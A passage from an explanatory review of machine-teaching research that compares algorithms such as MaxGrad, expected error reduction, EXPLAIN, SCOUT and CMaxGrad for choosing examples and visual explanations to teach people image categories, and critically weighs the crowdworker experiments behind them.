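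score(*x*) = exp(−2 *y f*(*x*))

An image that the network labels correctly with a confidence of 1 scores 0.14. An image for which it favors no label scores 1, and one that it labels wrongly with a confidence of 1 scores 7.4. MaxGrad therefore always shows the image that the simulated student currently gets most badly wrong.

The student would improve fastest by changing her rule in the direction that most steeply lowers the total loss on the whole collection of labelled images. She cannot work out this direction, because she has seen only a few of the images. But she already has the best rule for those few, so small changes to it would gain her nothing on them, and any further improvement must come from the images she has not seen. Wang and colleagues justify choosing the image with the steepest slope by proving that adding it brings the direction she will take as close as possible to the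 ideal one.

MaxGrad cannot distinguish a difficult image from a mislabelled one. Once the simulated student has learned roughly what a monarch looks like, a monarch labelled as another species becomes a strong candidate for the next example. This is harmful when teaching the true categories, but it could help when teaching a model's own answers, because the algorithm would then tend to pick conflict images.

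MaxGrad also does not require a survey of the rules that people use. Its simulated student is a network trained to recognise everyday objects but not the categories to be taught. Wang (2022), in *Scaling up Recognition in Expert Domains with Crowd-source Annotations*, notes that earlier researchers had used networks already trained on the subject, which in effect assumes that the student is an expert before the lesson starts. MaxGrad still has to assume that people and the network find the same images similar.

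### How well people learned from MaxGrad

The same thesis describes tests of MaxGrad on Mechanical Turk, with 40 workers for each set of images. One set showed five species of butterfly and the other showed handwritten versions of three similar Chinese characters. Each worker saw 20 teaching images and 20 test images in the same kind of session as before. The table gives the average percentage of test images workers sorted correctly.

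| How the teaching images were chosen | Butterflies | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|
| *Earlier study* | | |
| Random selection | 65.2 | 47.1 |
| STRICT | 65.0 | 51.5 |
| EXPLAIN | 68.3 | 65.4 |
| *Wang's experiments* | | |
| Random selection | 63.2 | 51.5 |
| Omniscient teacher | 70.1 | 64.4 |
| Imitation teacher | 72.7 | 64.5 |
| Black-box teacher | 76.1 | 64.4 |
| MaxGrad | 80.3 | 81.9 |

The earlier study is *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, whose own method, EXPLAIN, adds highlights to the feedback. The omniscient and imitation teachers come from *Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) and differ in how much information the teacher has about the student. The black-box teacher was developed later from the same approach. All three teachers assume a student who adjusts her rule a little after each image, using only that image.

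Guessing would give 20% for the butterflies and about 33% for the characters. People taught with MaxGrad scored 17 percentage points higher than the random-selection group on butterflies and 30 points higher on characters. Both gains are much larger than the six points that Johns and colleagues found. For the characters, people who saw random images scored only 18 points above guessing, so choosing the images well added more than practice did. An experimenter who had used only random images would have concluded that the characters were far harder to learn than they are.

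MaxGrad's lead over the other algorithms is less certain. On butterflies, it beat the black-box teacher by four points. If each method had 40 workers, this is about one standard error, so it could easily be luck. On the characters, it beat every alternative by at least 16 points, about four standard errors when measured against the other teachers in Wang's experiments. STRICT did no better than random selection on butterflies, which fits its weak advantage on woodpeckers. However, other researchers had extended the version used on butterflies to more than two categories and tested it on different workers.

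### Are people optimal learners?

Wang and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that people tend to learn at least as well as machine learning systems. They add that crowdworkers choose to take part and have their performance rated, so they have good reason to try. When Johns and colleagues designed their butterfly experiment, they argued instead that people are not optimal learners, because their memory for individual images is limited and unreliable, especially when a task is new.

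Wang also takes the fact that people scored higher on the test than the simulated student used in choosing their images as confirmation that the assumption is realistic. It is weaker evidence than that, because people may beat this particular network by being better at seeing the patterns on a wing, even if they have forgotten half of the examples.

The differences between workers are also evidence against the assumption. If everyone drew the best possible conclusion from the same 20 images, they would learn nearly the same rule and get similar scores. Their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, because each worker was tested on a different random set of 20 images. The standard deviation among people taught with MaxGrad was 20 points for the butterflies and 13 for the characters. MaxGrad's results suggest that an algorithm can choose good examples even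 when its model of the learner is inaccurate.

Like STRICT's model, this one leaves out forgetting. Each time MaxGrad adds an image, the simulated student goes through the whole teaching set ten times, whereas a person sees each image once. The model also leaves out any preference for simple rules and any prior ideas about the categories. It assumes that the learner can represent the target rule, because the student and the teacher search the same set of rules. Every concept is then learnable with enough images, so under this model a low score can only mean that the sequence was too short.

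The mistakes that people still make after teaching look more like those of STRICT's learner. In *A Machine Teaching Framework for Scalable Recognition*, Wang and Vasconcelos looked at which butterflies workers confused after training with several algorithms, including MaxGrad. When workers misidentified a species, they usually mistook it for one particular species out of the other four. This would happen if they had settled on a rule that was wrong about that pair, though the two species may simply look alike. Either way, a worker who confuses two species needs more examples of those two. Unlike a fixed sequence of images, CMaxGrad, which Wang and Vasconcelos developed from MaxGrad, can respond to such mistakes, and it does so with explanations.

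## Adapting the sequence to each learner

A program that records each answer can show more images from the categories a learner keeps confusing and fewer from those she already knows. Expected error reduction, the algorithm that did best in the study by Johns and colleagues, works this way. Before each image, it estimates how the learner would label every image she has not yet seen, then picks the one that should most reduce her errors. It assumes only that a learner tends to give similar images the same label, and does not require a theory of how people form rules.

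### Spreading answers over a graph

The program first scores the similarity of every pair of images, which gives a graph, or network of weighted links:

w_ij = exp(−γ ‖x_i − x_j‖²)

Here x_i is a list of 50 numbers that describes image *i*, and the double bars stand for the distance between two such lists. Johns and colleagues set γ to 0.025, so the similarity of two images is 0.54 at a distance of 5 and 0.08 at a distance of 10.

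The learner's answers then spread along the links. If she has called an image a monarch, the program gives "monarch" a probability of 1 for that image, even if she was wrong. For an image she has not seen, the probability of each answer is the average of its probabilities for all the other images, weighted by similarity. The unseen images depend on each other too, so the program solves for all of them at once:

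F_u = (S_uu − W_uu)⁻¹ W_ut F_t

F_t is the table of the learner's answers so far, with a row for each image and a column for each category, and F_u is the table of predicted answers for the unseen images. W_ut holds the similarities between unseen and answered images, and W_uu holds the similarities among the unseen images. S_uu is a diagonal matrix containing each unseen image's total similarity to the whole collection.

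To choose the next image, the program calculates what would happen if the learner correctly labeled each unseen image. For each one, it spreads the correct answer to the remaining images and adds up the probabilities that the learner would label them wrongly. It then shows the image that gives the lowest total.

Suppose a learner has correctly named one monarch and one viceroy, a similar-looking species. Three photographs of monarchs remain. A and B are typical, while C shows a faded specimen that resembles hardly anything else in the collection.

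| Unseen monarch | Similarity to the answered monarch | Similarity to the answered viceroy | Similarity to other unseen images | Predicted chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 to B | 50% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 to A | 50% |
| C | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | 40% |

The prediction for A is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.5 for B. For C, it is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.03) = 0.4. If the learner labels A correctly, the prediction for B rises to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The expected errors are then 0.2 on B and 0.6 on C, or 0.8 in total. A correct answer on C would leave the predictions for A and B at 0.5 each, for a total of 1.0 expected errors. The program therefore shows A, though B would do equally well.

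The program's next choice depends on the learner's answer. If she gets A right, she will probably get B right too, so the program moves on to C. If she mistakes A for a viceroy, the predicted chance that she will get B right falls to 0.2, and the program shows her B.

### What the answers added

Johns and colleagues compared five ways of choosing teaching images from four image sets: butterflies, leaves, handwritten Chinese characters and seabed species. Each of the 20 combinations had 25 to 35 participants, who saw three teaching images per category. The table gives test scores averaged over the four sets, and the p-values compare each method with expected error reduction.

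| How the program chose images | Test score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error reduction | 73% | |
| Random selection | 67% | 0.0138 |
| Worst predicted | 66% | 0.0027 |
| Fixed order from the same algorithm | 64% | < 0.0001 |
| Images from the centre of each category | 58% | < 0.0001 |

The fixed order, which Johns and colleagues produced with the same algorithm by assuming that every answer would be correct, gives the clearest evidence about adaptation. In the example, it would show C after A even to a learner who had just called A a viceroy. Learners taught in the fixed order scored nine percentage points lower than those taught adaptively, and slightly lower than the random-selection group. In one session with Chinese characters, the fixed order mostly showed two of the characters while the learner was doing badly on the third.

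"Worst predicted" always shows the image with the lowest estimated chance of a correct answer, which is C in the example. Unusual images have few close neighbours to raise that estimate, so the method keeps choosing them, even though a correct answer on one hardly improves the predictions for others. People taught this way improved little during the session and finished it with a weak idea of how each category varies.

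People learned well from MaxGrad, even though it also picks the image that its simulated student gets most badly wrong. This may be because that student is a neural network, which can sometimes recognise an odd photograph by one feature it shares with ordinary ones, whereas the graph uses only overall similarity.

Expected error reduction only tied for second place on the leaves, where people expected each genus to have one typical look. The graph can represent a genus made up of several species that look different, because answers spread mainly between close neighbours. But when a learner who expects a single look misidentifies an unfamiliar species, the program treats the error as a gap in her knowledge of that region. It cannot represent her mistaken belief about the whole category, and with about three images per genus it had little chance of correcting that belief by accident. Telling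 participants that each group contained several species might have helped more than choosing better images.

The program also never revises a learner's answer. If a learner calls a monarch a viceroy and then sees the correct name, her mistake still affects its predictions. Johns and colleagues considered letting people relabel images, but worried that the program would repeat the same images until people learned to cheat.

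### When adaptation helps in theory

For some idealised learners, the teacher gains nothing by watching the answers. Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, study a "version space" learner. She eliminates rules as Goldman and Kearns's learner does, but holds one of the remaining rules at a time. After each example, she adopts the remaining rule *h*′ with the lowest σ(*h*′; *h*), which measures her reluctance to move to *h*′ from her current rule *h*.

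If the learner's preference σ depends only on the new rule, the best adaptive teacher and the best fixed sequence need the same number of examples in the worst case. Both must rule out every rival rule that the learner likes at least as much as the target, and those rivals are the same whichever rule she holds now.

Adaptation can help if a learner's reluctance to adopt a new rule depends on her current one, for example because she prefers small changes. She must also be indifferent between some of the rules she could adopt next. Otherwise, a teacher who knew her starting rule and preferences could predict which rule she would adopt at each step.

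Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which the target is one or two hidden rectangles. The teacher reveals cells one at a time, green if they lie inside the target and blue if they lie outside, and the learner redraws her rectangles to fit. Suppose she starts with two rectangles when the target has only one, and the unwanted rectangle covers 64 cells. A teacher who cannot see how she shrinks it may have to reveal all 64. A teacher who can see her drawing reveals a cell near the middle, sees which part she keeps, and repeats this with that part. If she drops at least half of what remains each time, seven cells are enough.

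People seem to prefer small changes. Chen and colleagues asked 215 Mechanical Turk workers to redraw their rectangles as the revealed cells changed. When people had needed two rectangles but one was now enough, they kept two in 89% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that their interface may have encouraged this, because it let people drag the edges of an existing rectangle.

Another 200 workers learned from the adaptive teacher, SetCover or random cells. The adaptive teacher needed significantly fewer examples, and its advantage was large when people had to give up a rectangle. SetCover did nearly as well when the target had two rectangles. But SetCover relies on cruder assumptions about the learner, and Chen and colleagues did not test a fixed sequence based on their own learner model, so the adaptive teacher's lead may come as much from its better learner model as from tracking people's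 moves. The adaptive teacher also had access to each person's whole rule on the screen, while a teacher using photographs gets only the name the person clicks.

The proofs assume that the teacher knows the learner's starting rule and preferences. In practice, the learner's answers are valuable partly because they reveal both. In *Toward In-Context Teaching*, Ross and Andreas (2024) studied how to teach students whose misconceptions the teacher has to discover, in subjects such as fraction arithmetic. Both their adaptive program AToM and large language models taught people better than random examples did. This comparison also does not show how much of the gain came from adapting and how much from choosing better examples in general.

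### Responding to particular confusions

A cleaner test comes from research on perceptual learning, in which practice lastingly improves people's ability to tell things apart by sight. In *Adaptively triggered comparisons enhance perceptual category learning*, Jacoby, Massey and Kellman (2024) taught undergraduates to name 22 unfamiliar men from photographs. Whenever a student confused the same two men twice, the student soon saw photographs of both side by side and had to pick the one with a given name. Training continued until the student had named each man correctly four times in a row, in under five seconds each time.

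In the first experiment, 38 students had these comparisons and 38 saw only single photographs. Those with comparisons needed 346 trials on average, significantly fewer than the others. Since this difference could be due to the comparisons alone, the control group in the second experiment had just as many comparisons, but the students' own errors did not determine them. Students whose errors triggered the comparisons still gained more accuracy for the effort they invested. The tests included a new photograph of each man and took place both immediately and a week later, so they measured more than short-term memory for pictures.

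### Teaching people who forget

Expected error reduction treats an answer from the start of a session like one from a moment ago. Hunziker, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner*, model memory directly. The chance that a learner remembers an item *d* steps after last seeing it is

recall = 2^(−*d*/*h*), with *h* = 2^(*a n*₊ + *b n*₋ + *c*)

Here *h* is the half-life of the memory, *n*₊ and *n*₋ count the learner's correct and incorrect answers on the item, and *a*, *b* and *c* describe how well she retains it. For rare animals, Hunziker and colleagues set *a* to 3, *b* to 1.5 and *c* to 0. One correct answer then gives a half-life of 8 steps and a 42% chance of recall after 10 steps. One incorrect answer gives a half-life of 2.8 steps and a 9% chance of recall after 10 steps. A second correct answer raises the half-life to 64 steps.

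At each step, the program shows the flashcard that adds most to expected recall, averaged over all the items and the whole session. Hunziker and colleagues compared this method with three simpler schedules. Each Mechanical Turk worker saw 40 cards covering 15 items. Each schedule had 20 workers for German words and 80 for animals. The table gives the average gain in quiz scores from before to after teaching, in percentage points.

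| Schedule | German words | Animal species |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain in expected recall | 57.2 | 47.5 |
| Card most likely to have slipped from memory | 48.7 | 41.1 |
| Fixed rotation | 46.2 | 39.0 |
| Random | 46.7 | 25.1 |

The advantage with German words is less certain than it looks. Hunziker and colleagues treated the results of 20 people on 15 words as 300 independent observations, although one person's results tend to be correlated. Even with this assumption, the comparison with showing the card most likely to have been forgotten gave a p-value of 0.065, above the usual 0.05 threshold. They also chose the memory settings themselves instead of fitting them to the participants.

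Each species in this experiment had a single photograph, so people could succeed by memorising it without learning to recognise the species in other images. A program that teaches visual categories would have to vary the images, as Jacoby and colleagues did with faces, as well as plan when to repeat each category. Sessions lasted about 25 minutes, too short to show whether the schedule helps people remember for weeks.

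### Estimating what the learner sees

An adaptive teacher can misread a learner's answers if it measures similarity differently from the learner. Johns and colleagues took their measure from a neural network they had trained further on the correct categories. Two butterflies that this network places far apart may look almost identical to a beginner. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024) addresses this problem and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. It included an experiment in which 480 people learned from simulated teachers whose representations matched theirs to different degrees.

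In *Visual Knowledge Tracing*, Kondapaneni, Perona and Mac Aodha (2022) instead estimate the relevant features from people's answers. They collected data from 150 people for each of three tasks: classifying butterflies, retinal scans and artificial objects called Greebles. Each person saw 30 random images with feedback and 15 without. One neural network reduces each image to 16 numbers, which are the same for everyone. Another takes a person's history of images, answers and correct labels, and predicts how that person weighs the numbers at each step. The researchers trained both networks on some participants and tested them on others.

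This method predicted people's answers better than a single unchanging classifier for everyone on butterflies and retinal scans. Its average precision, which is 100% when predictions are perfect, was about eight percentage points higher on butterflies and about six points higher on retinal scans. On the retinal test images it scored 74–75%, compared with 69% for assuming that everyone would answer correctly. The unchanging classifier did about three points better on the Greebles, where people learned least and there was little change to trace.

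The predictions also became much worse without the correct label of each image, so some of the method's success may come from knowing which categories people find hard. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that their method could guide a teacher, but they did not test this.

When the aim is to teach what a model has learned, features estimated from beginners' answers are not enough, because they miss any detail that the model relies on but no participant yet notices. The teacher would need the model's features to know what to teach and the learner's features to know where to start.

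The learner's features may not stay fixed either. In *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, Jacoby and Kellman (2026) taught people without medical training to recognize ten kinds of skin lesion. Before and after 500 training trials, participants rated how similar pairs of images looked. They report that learning the categories changed perceived similarity. A fixed graph may be adequate for a session of 15 butterflies, but it is harder to defend for 500 trials.

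### What adaptation does to the measurement

Two people taught by an adaptive teacher may reach the same score after 15 largely different images, whereas a fixed sequence shows everyone the same 15. The number of examples needed then depends on the concept, the person and the teacher. If one concept takes 20 images and another takes 40, the second may be harder to see, or the teacher may be worse at interpreting people's mistakes about it. Comparing concepts this way requires the same teacher and similar learners, and even then the teacher may suit one concept better.

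Learners' answers during training are a poor substitute for a held-out test, because the teacher controls how hard the questions are. Johns and colleagues drew each person's test images at random, with equal numbers from every category, so the adaptive teacher could not affect how hard the test was.

To isolate the effect of adaptation, an experimenter could record the sequence chosen for one learner and show it to another. Both would see the same images in the same order, but the sequence would depend only on the first learner's answers. If learners who received adapted sequences did no better than those who received recorded ones, the benefit would come from the images themselves.

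Letting the teacher decide when to stop can also end lessons too early. *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (2025) simulated teachers who tracked what their students probably believed. As one such teacher gained experience from 40 earlier concepts, the average share of students who identified the target rose from 81% to 91%. Yet the number of lessons in which every student succeeded fell from 102 to 40 out of 300, because the teacher could stop before everyone had enough information. A short lesson may therefore reflect the teacher's confidence more than the learner's progress, so the experimenter should decide when to stop based on the learner's accuracy on separate images.

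## Showing learners where to look and what would change the answer

Johns and colleagues told learners the correct name after each guess and left them to work out which part of the picture justified it. EXPLAIN, the algorithm from *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, adds a highlight to the feedback, much as a field guide points to the part that matters. Counterfactual explanations use two images and mark what would have to change in one for a model to put it in the other's category. Both methods can raise test scores by drawing attention to the right place, but also by making people look longer, showing them extra examples or hiding misleading parts of the image. An experiment needs a different control group to rule out each of these other causes.

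### How EXPLAIN makes and rates its highlights

EXPLAIN's highlights are class activation maps, which come from the last stages of a neural network. A set of filters there scans the image on a coarse grid, and each filter responds to a particular visual pattern. The network scores a category by adding up the responses over the whole grid, with a positive or negative weight for each filter. A class activation map shows the same sum for each position separately:

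e(*j*) = Σ *w*_k *f*_k(*j*) + *b*

Here *f*_k(*j*) is the response of filter *k* at position *j*, *w*_k is the filter's weight for the category, and *b* is a constant. Suppose one filter responds to black bands and another to white spots, and their weights for "viceroy" are 1.5 and −1. At a point on the wing where their responses are 2 and 0.5, the map's value is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, plus the constant. EXPLAIN uses 64 filters and rescales each map to run from 0 to 1. It always uses the weights of the true category, even for an image the network would misclassify, so the highlights explain the true label, which may differ from the network's answer.

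Some highlights are easier to read than others. EXPLAIN estimates a highlight's difficulty by its entropy:

diff(e) = −(1/*J*) Σ e(*j*) log e(*j*)

*J* is the number of pixels. A pixel with a value of 0 or 1 adds nothing to the sum, while one with a value of 0.5 adds 0.35. A sharp bright patch on a dark background therefore counts as easy, and a grey smear over the whole butterfly counts as hard. Entropy does not measure whether the patch is in a useful place, so a sharp highlight on a leaf behind the butterfly would also count as easy.

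To choose images, EXPLAIN starts with STRICT's learner model, in which each image lowers the weight of the rules that get it wrong. It then multiplies the weights by two further factors:

E = 1 / (1 + exp(−β diff(e)))

D = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ dist(*x*)))

dist(*x*) is the average squared distance between an image and the others in its category. The researchers added D because STRICT tended to pick outliers. They added E because they expected learners to reject wrong rules more confidently after a clear explanation. Both factors start at 0.5 and approach 1, D as the image becomes less typical and E as the highlight becomes harder to read.

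The printed formulas cannot represent this effect on the learner. E and D multiply the weight of every rule by the same amount, including the correct one, so they cancel out when the weights are rescaled to add up to one. The simulated learner holds the same beliefs after a clear highlight as after a blurred one. The two factors matter only because EXPLAIN, like STRICT, skips the rescaling when it ranks the candidate images. It picks the image with the lowest value of

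E × D × (error left after the image)

where the last term adds up the rules' error rates, each multiplied by the rule's unscaled weight. Suppose image A would leave an error of 0.10 but has about the most blurred highlight possible, while image B would leave 0.11 and has a perfectly sharp one. With β at 1, the researchers' setting, E is about 0.59 for A and 0.50 for B, if we ignore a correction for each category's average difficulty. For equally typical images, the comparison is then between 0.059 and 0.055, and EXPLAIN shows B.

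Sharpness has a limited effect because, within a category, it lowers an image's score by at most 15%. Once the program has chosen an image, that image's factors scale all later scores equally, so they don't affect which images it chooses next. EXPLAIN therefore amounts to STRICT with a filter for typical images and sharp highlights. It doesn't model what a person learns from a highlight, which only an experiment with people can measure.

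### What highlights added for butterflies and retinal scans

Each group in the experiment had about 40 Mechanical Turk workers. They saw 20 teaching images and then sorted 20 random test images without highlights or feedback. In the groups with highlights, the feedback screen switched between the plain and the highlighted image every half second. The butterflies belonged to five species, three of which look alike. The retinal scans showed a normal retina, macular edema (swelling at the centre of the retina) or fluid under the retina. Retina specialists had labelled the scans.

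| Teaching images and feedback | Butterflies | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 33% |
| Random images, name only | 65.20% | 51.05% |
| Random images, name and highlight | 67.31% | 62.58% |
| STRICT, name only | 65.00% | 64.63% |
| EXPLAIN, name and highlight | 68.33% | 72.38% |

These averages come without standard deviations. In Wang's later butterfly experiments, which used the same group size and kind of test, individual workers' scores had a standard deviation of nearly 20 points. If scores varied as much here, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 4.5 points. EXPLAIN's three-point lead over random images on the butterflies could then easily be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain its 21-point lead on the retinal scans. EXPLAIN also did no better than random selection on handwritten Chinese characters until the researchers changed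 its measure of similarity and graded its highlights by hand.

On the retinal scans, adding highlights to random images raised scores by 11.5 points, about two and a half standard errors. The researchers think highlights worked well there because the scans line up with each other and have no confusing background, so the highlights could pick out the signs of disease. Using EXPLAIN's images instead of random ones added another ten points. EXPLAIN's eight-point lead over STRICT is harder to interpret, because the two groups differed in both images and feedback, and no group saw EXPLAIN's images without highlights. Everyone taught by EXPLAIN also saw the same 20 images, so part of the result may be due to that particular sequence.

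The highlights may have helped by showing people where to look, but the flashing may also have held their attention for longer. All groups had to wait at least two seconds after the feedback but had no maximum viewing time. Flashing highlights in random places would have tested whether attention alone explained the benefit. In Colin and colleagues' own experiment, highlights unrelated to the model did not help, which makes that explanation less likely here. The highlights are also unlikely to have helped by hiding distractions, since the plain image kept coming back.

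Even if the location of the highlight explains the whole gain, people may not have learned anything specific to the network, because a specialist's circle around the fluid might have taught them just as well. To find out, an experimenter would need another group whose highlights came from a specialist.

### Swapping parts of two birds

A highlight on a viceroy shows which parts count towards "viceroy", but a learner who has just called it a monarch needs to know what rules out "monarch". Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, address this kind of question by replacing parts of one photograph, such as a crested auklet, with parts of another, such as a red-faced cormorant. Their network turns each photograph into a grid of 49 cells, with 512 numbers per cell, and predicts the species from the grid. The method replaces one of the auklet's cells with one of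 the cormorant's and runs the rest of the network again. It tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 replacements and keeps the one that most raises the probability of "cormorant". It repeats this search until the network's answer changes, which took 5.3 replacements on average for similar species.

The learner sees both photographs with the exchanged parts marked. The exchange happens inside the network, so nobody has to generate a realistic picture of an auklet with a cormorant's beak. Unlike a class activation map, the method also tests directly whether a change alters the network's answer.

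Goyal and colleagues tried this on 26 graduate students in machine learning. In each session, a student learned to tell apart two species called Alpha and Bravo from nine training images, then sorted five new ones from memory. After a mistake, some students learned only that they were wrong, and their test scores averaged 71.09%. Others also saw a highlight made with Grad-CAM, a later relative of the class activation map, and averaged 74.29%. Those who saw a counterfactual explanation averaged 78.77%.

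The differences are in the expected order but are weak evidence. Counterfactual explanations did better than no explanation at a confidence level of 87%, and better than Grad-CAM at only 51%, compared with the usual standard of 95%. Goyal and colleagues accept that the comparison with ordinary highlights needs further study. In a follow-up with nine people who knew no machine learning, the scores were 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with counterfactual ones. This effect looks larger, but the nine people gave only 225 test answers. Even if these were independent and evenly divided between the two conditions, the difference would be about 1.7 standard errors.

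A counterfactual explanation also puts a second bird, in a similar pose, next to the one the learner got wrong, and seeing the two together may help by itself. In the experiments by Jacoby and colleagues, students needed fewer trials if the faces being confused were shown to them side by side, with nothing marked on the photographs. Showing some learners both birds without markings would separate the effect of the comparison from that of the explanation. Showing explanations after every answer would also help, because showing them only after mistakes gives the most explanations to the people who are learning least.

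### SCOUT and its two control groups

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, replaced the search with a calculation that was more than 50 times faster on one common network and more than 1,000 times faster on another. For an image of category A and a rival category B, SCOUT multiplies three maps:

d = a_A × (max a_B − a_B) × a_s

The map a_A gives each position's contribution to the network's score for A, a_B gives its contribution to the score for B, and a_s gives its contribution to the network's confidence. The product is large only at positions that contribute a lot to the score for A and to the confidence, but little to the score for B. SCOUT then repeats this for an image of B with the roles reversed, and marks the highest-scoring region in each image.

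Male cardinals and summer tanagers are both red. Suppose a point on a cardinal's breast contributes 0.8 to both species, the highest value on the tanager map. Then max a_B − a_B is zero, so the point's product is zero. A point on the cardinal's black face contributes 0.7 to "cardinal", 0.1 to "tanager" and 0.9 to confidence, so its product is 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.44, and SCOUT marks the face. Unlike the method of Goyal and colleagues, SCOUT does not check that changing the marked region would change the network's answer.

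The teaching experiment used two warblers that people cannot tell apart by colour alone. Before the lesson, every learner answered "don't know" to all 20 images. They then studied ten pairs of birds with the marked regions lit and the rest darkened, and averaged 95% when sorting 20 birds without any markings. The average was 60% for a group that saw randomly chosen regions lit and 77% for a group that saw each whole image lit.

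The group with fully lit images is the control that the earlier experiments lacked. It saw pairs of birds without the explanations, so side-by-side comparison alone cannot account for the 18-point difference between 77% and 95%. The random group's 60% is a less useful baseline, because Wang and Vasconcelos told learners not to be distracted by the darkened parts, which in that group included parts they needed. It does show that lighting an arbitrary region doesn't help, which counts against the idea that any marking works by making people look harder.

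Darkening still both points to one region and hides the others. Outlining the region while keeping the whole image visible could have shown whether pointing was enough. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the paper reports neither the number of learners nor a significance test and covers only one pair of species. The "don't know" answers don't establish that people began at chance, since they might have scored above 50% if forced to guess.

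### Matching the parts

To make sense to a learner, an explanation should compare the same part in both images, such as a beak with a beak. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) found in *Making Heads or Tails* that earlier methods often fail to do this. When they applied the method of Goyal and colleagues to birds, the best single replacement involved the same body part in both images only 17% of the time, compared with 18% for SCOUT.

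Their own method chooses replacements in a similar way to Goyal and colleagues, but adds a term for how alike the two cells are:

log(probability of the other species) + 0.4 × log(similarity of the two cells)

The similarity comes from a second network that learned from unlabelled images and tends to group beaks with beaks and wings with wings. With this term and a choice of several images of the other species, the match rose to 40%. But when only one image of the other species was available, changing the network's answer took an average of 6.8 replacements with the term and 5.5 without it. The comparisons that are easiest for a person to follow are therefore not always the ones that most affect the network's answer, and an experimenter who wants to teach the network's own concept has to choose between them.

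Vandenhende and colleagues hired 25 Mechanical Turk workers and used 155 pairs of species, labeling the two species in each pair class A and class B. For each species pair, the workers saw ten pairs of photographs, each photograph with one region marked by the method being tested and the rest blurred. They then sorted unmarked test images. The researchers ran the experiment once with random photographs and once with photographs for which their method had the largest advantage in matching parts.

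| Method | Random photographs | Photographs that favour matching parts |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| SCOUT | 77.4% | 62.8% |
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 80.5% | 82.1% |

Scores for the two older methods fell by more than 12 points in the right-hand column, which suggests that mismatched parts hurt learning. That column exaggerates the typical benefit, which is closer to the three or four points in the middle column. The paper gives no significance test for either column, and since 25 people worked on 155 pairs of species, many of the answers came from the same person.

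The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show that any of the methods is better than ten plain pairs of photographs. SCOUT's 77.4% here is far below its 95% on the two warblers. The set-ups differed in several ways, but the gap is a reason not to treat the warbler result as typical.

### Choosing images and explanations together

MaxGrad, which repeatedly shows the image that a simulated student gets most badly wrong, gives no explanations. CMaxGrad, developed from it by Wang and Vasconcelos, uses SCOUT's explanations both to choose the images and to give feedback on them. It scores each image by

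α ξ(image) + (1 − α) ξ(marked region)

where ξ measures how badly the simulated student misclassifies what it receives. For the second term, the program replaces everything outside the marked region with a uniform colour. With α at 0.5, an image that scores 2.0 as a whole but 0 on its marked region gets 1.0, and an image that scores 1.4 and 1.0 gets 1.2. CMaxGrad shows the second image, whose deciding part is itself hard for the student.

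EXPLAIN prioritizes typical images with easy highlights, whereas CMaxGrad tends to choose butterflies that are partly hidden, camouflaged or in unusual poses. Wang and Vasconcelos argue that such images force people to attend to the essential features.

The sequence is the same for everyone, but the feedback depends on the learner's mistake. Someone who calls a viceroy a monarch sees the viceroy next to a monarch, with the features that separate them circled on each image and the rest of both images still visible. Someone who calls it a queen sees a different comparison. Wang and Vasconcelos also added these explanations to random images and to MaxGrad's images, with 40 workers in each experiment.

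| Teaching images and feedback | Butterflies | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|
| Random images, name only | 65.2% | 47.1% |
| Random images with explanations | 74.6% | 71.1% |
| MaxGrad, name only | 80.3% | 81.9% |
| MaxGrad with explanations | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| CMaxGrad | 84.1% | 84.6% |

Explanations greatly improved the scores of people who saw random images. The scores in the first row match those from the 2018 experiment with EXPLAIN, so they probably come from other workers. The gains are still 11 and 20 points when measured against Wang's own random-selection groups, which scored 63.2% and 51.5%. But explanations added only two or three points for people who saw MaxGrad's images. A well-chosen image may already show people which feature matters, which would leave less for an explanation to add.

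Wang and Vasconcelos call CMaxGrad's improvement over MaxGrad significant. They also take its lead over MaxGrad with explanations as a sign that images and explanations should be chosen together. Their standard deviations do not support either claim. On the butterflies, CMaxGrad leads MaxGrad by 0.9 standard errors and MaxGrad with explanations by 0.2.

The gain with random images has the same weakness as the result of Goyal and colleagues. After each mistake, the learner saw a second labelled image, so a learner who made eight mistakes saw 28 butterflies, while someone in the name-only group saw 20. Pairs without circles would have controlled for the extra images, as the fully lit pairs did in the SCOUT experiment.

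The researchers also tested CMaxGrad for its intended purpose, training annotators. A classifier trained on 300 butterfly images labelled by experts reached 59.4% accuracy. Adding 1,244 images labelled by workers taught with CMaxGrad raised accuracy to 77.5%, compared with 74.7% when the workers were taught with MaxGrad. The explanations came from a network trained on the same 300 expert labels, so they seem to have been of some use even though the network was often wrong. On five species of gull, the workers' labels raised accuracy from 58.3% to 60.2%, or about three more of the 149 test images classified correctly.

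### How much of the concept an explanation covers

Darkening or blurring most of an image ensures that learners use the marked region, but it also limits what they can learn. Learners may fail because the region left out something essential, in which case the whole concept might still be learnable. They may also succeed by learning one mark that separates two species, while the network relies on many. Researchers can check for this by covering that mark in some test images. If the learners' accuracy drops to chance and the network's does not, the learners have learned only part of its rule.

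The marked region is also smaller than the area the network uses. In one of the networks that Vandenhende and colleagues used, a single cell can take in information from a square 212 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. A learner who sees a sharp box around a beak, with the rest blurred, therefore has less information than the network had.

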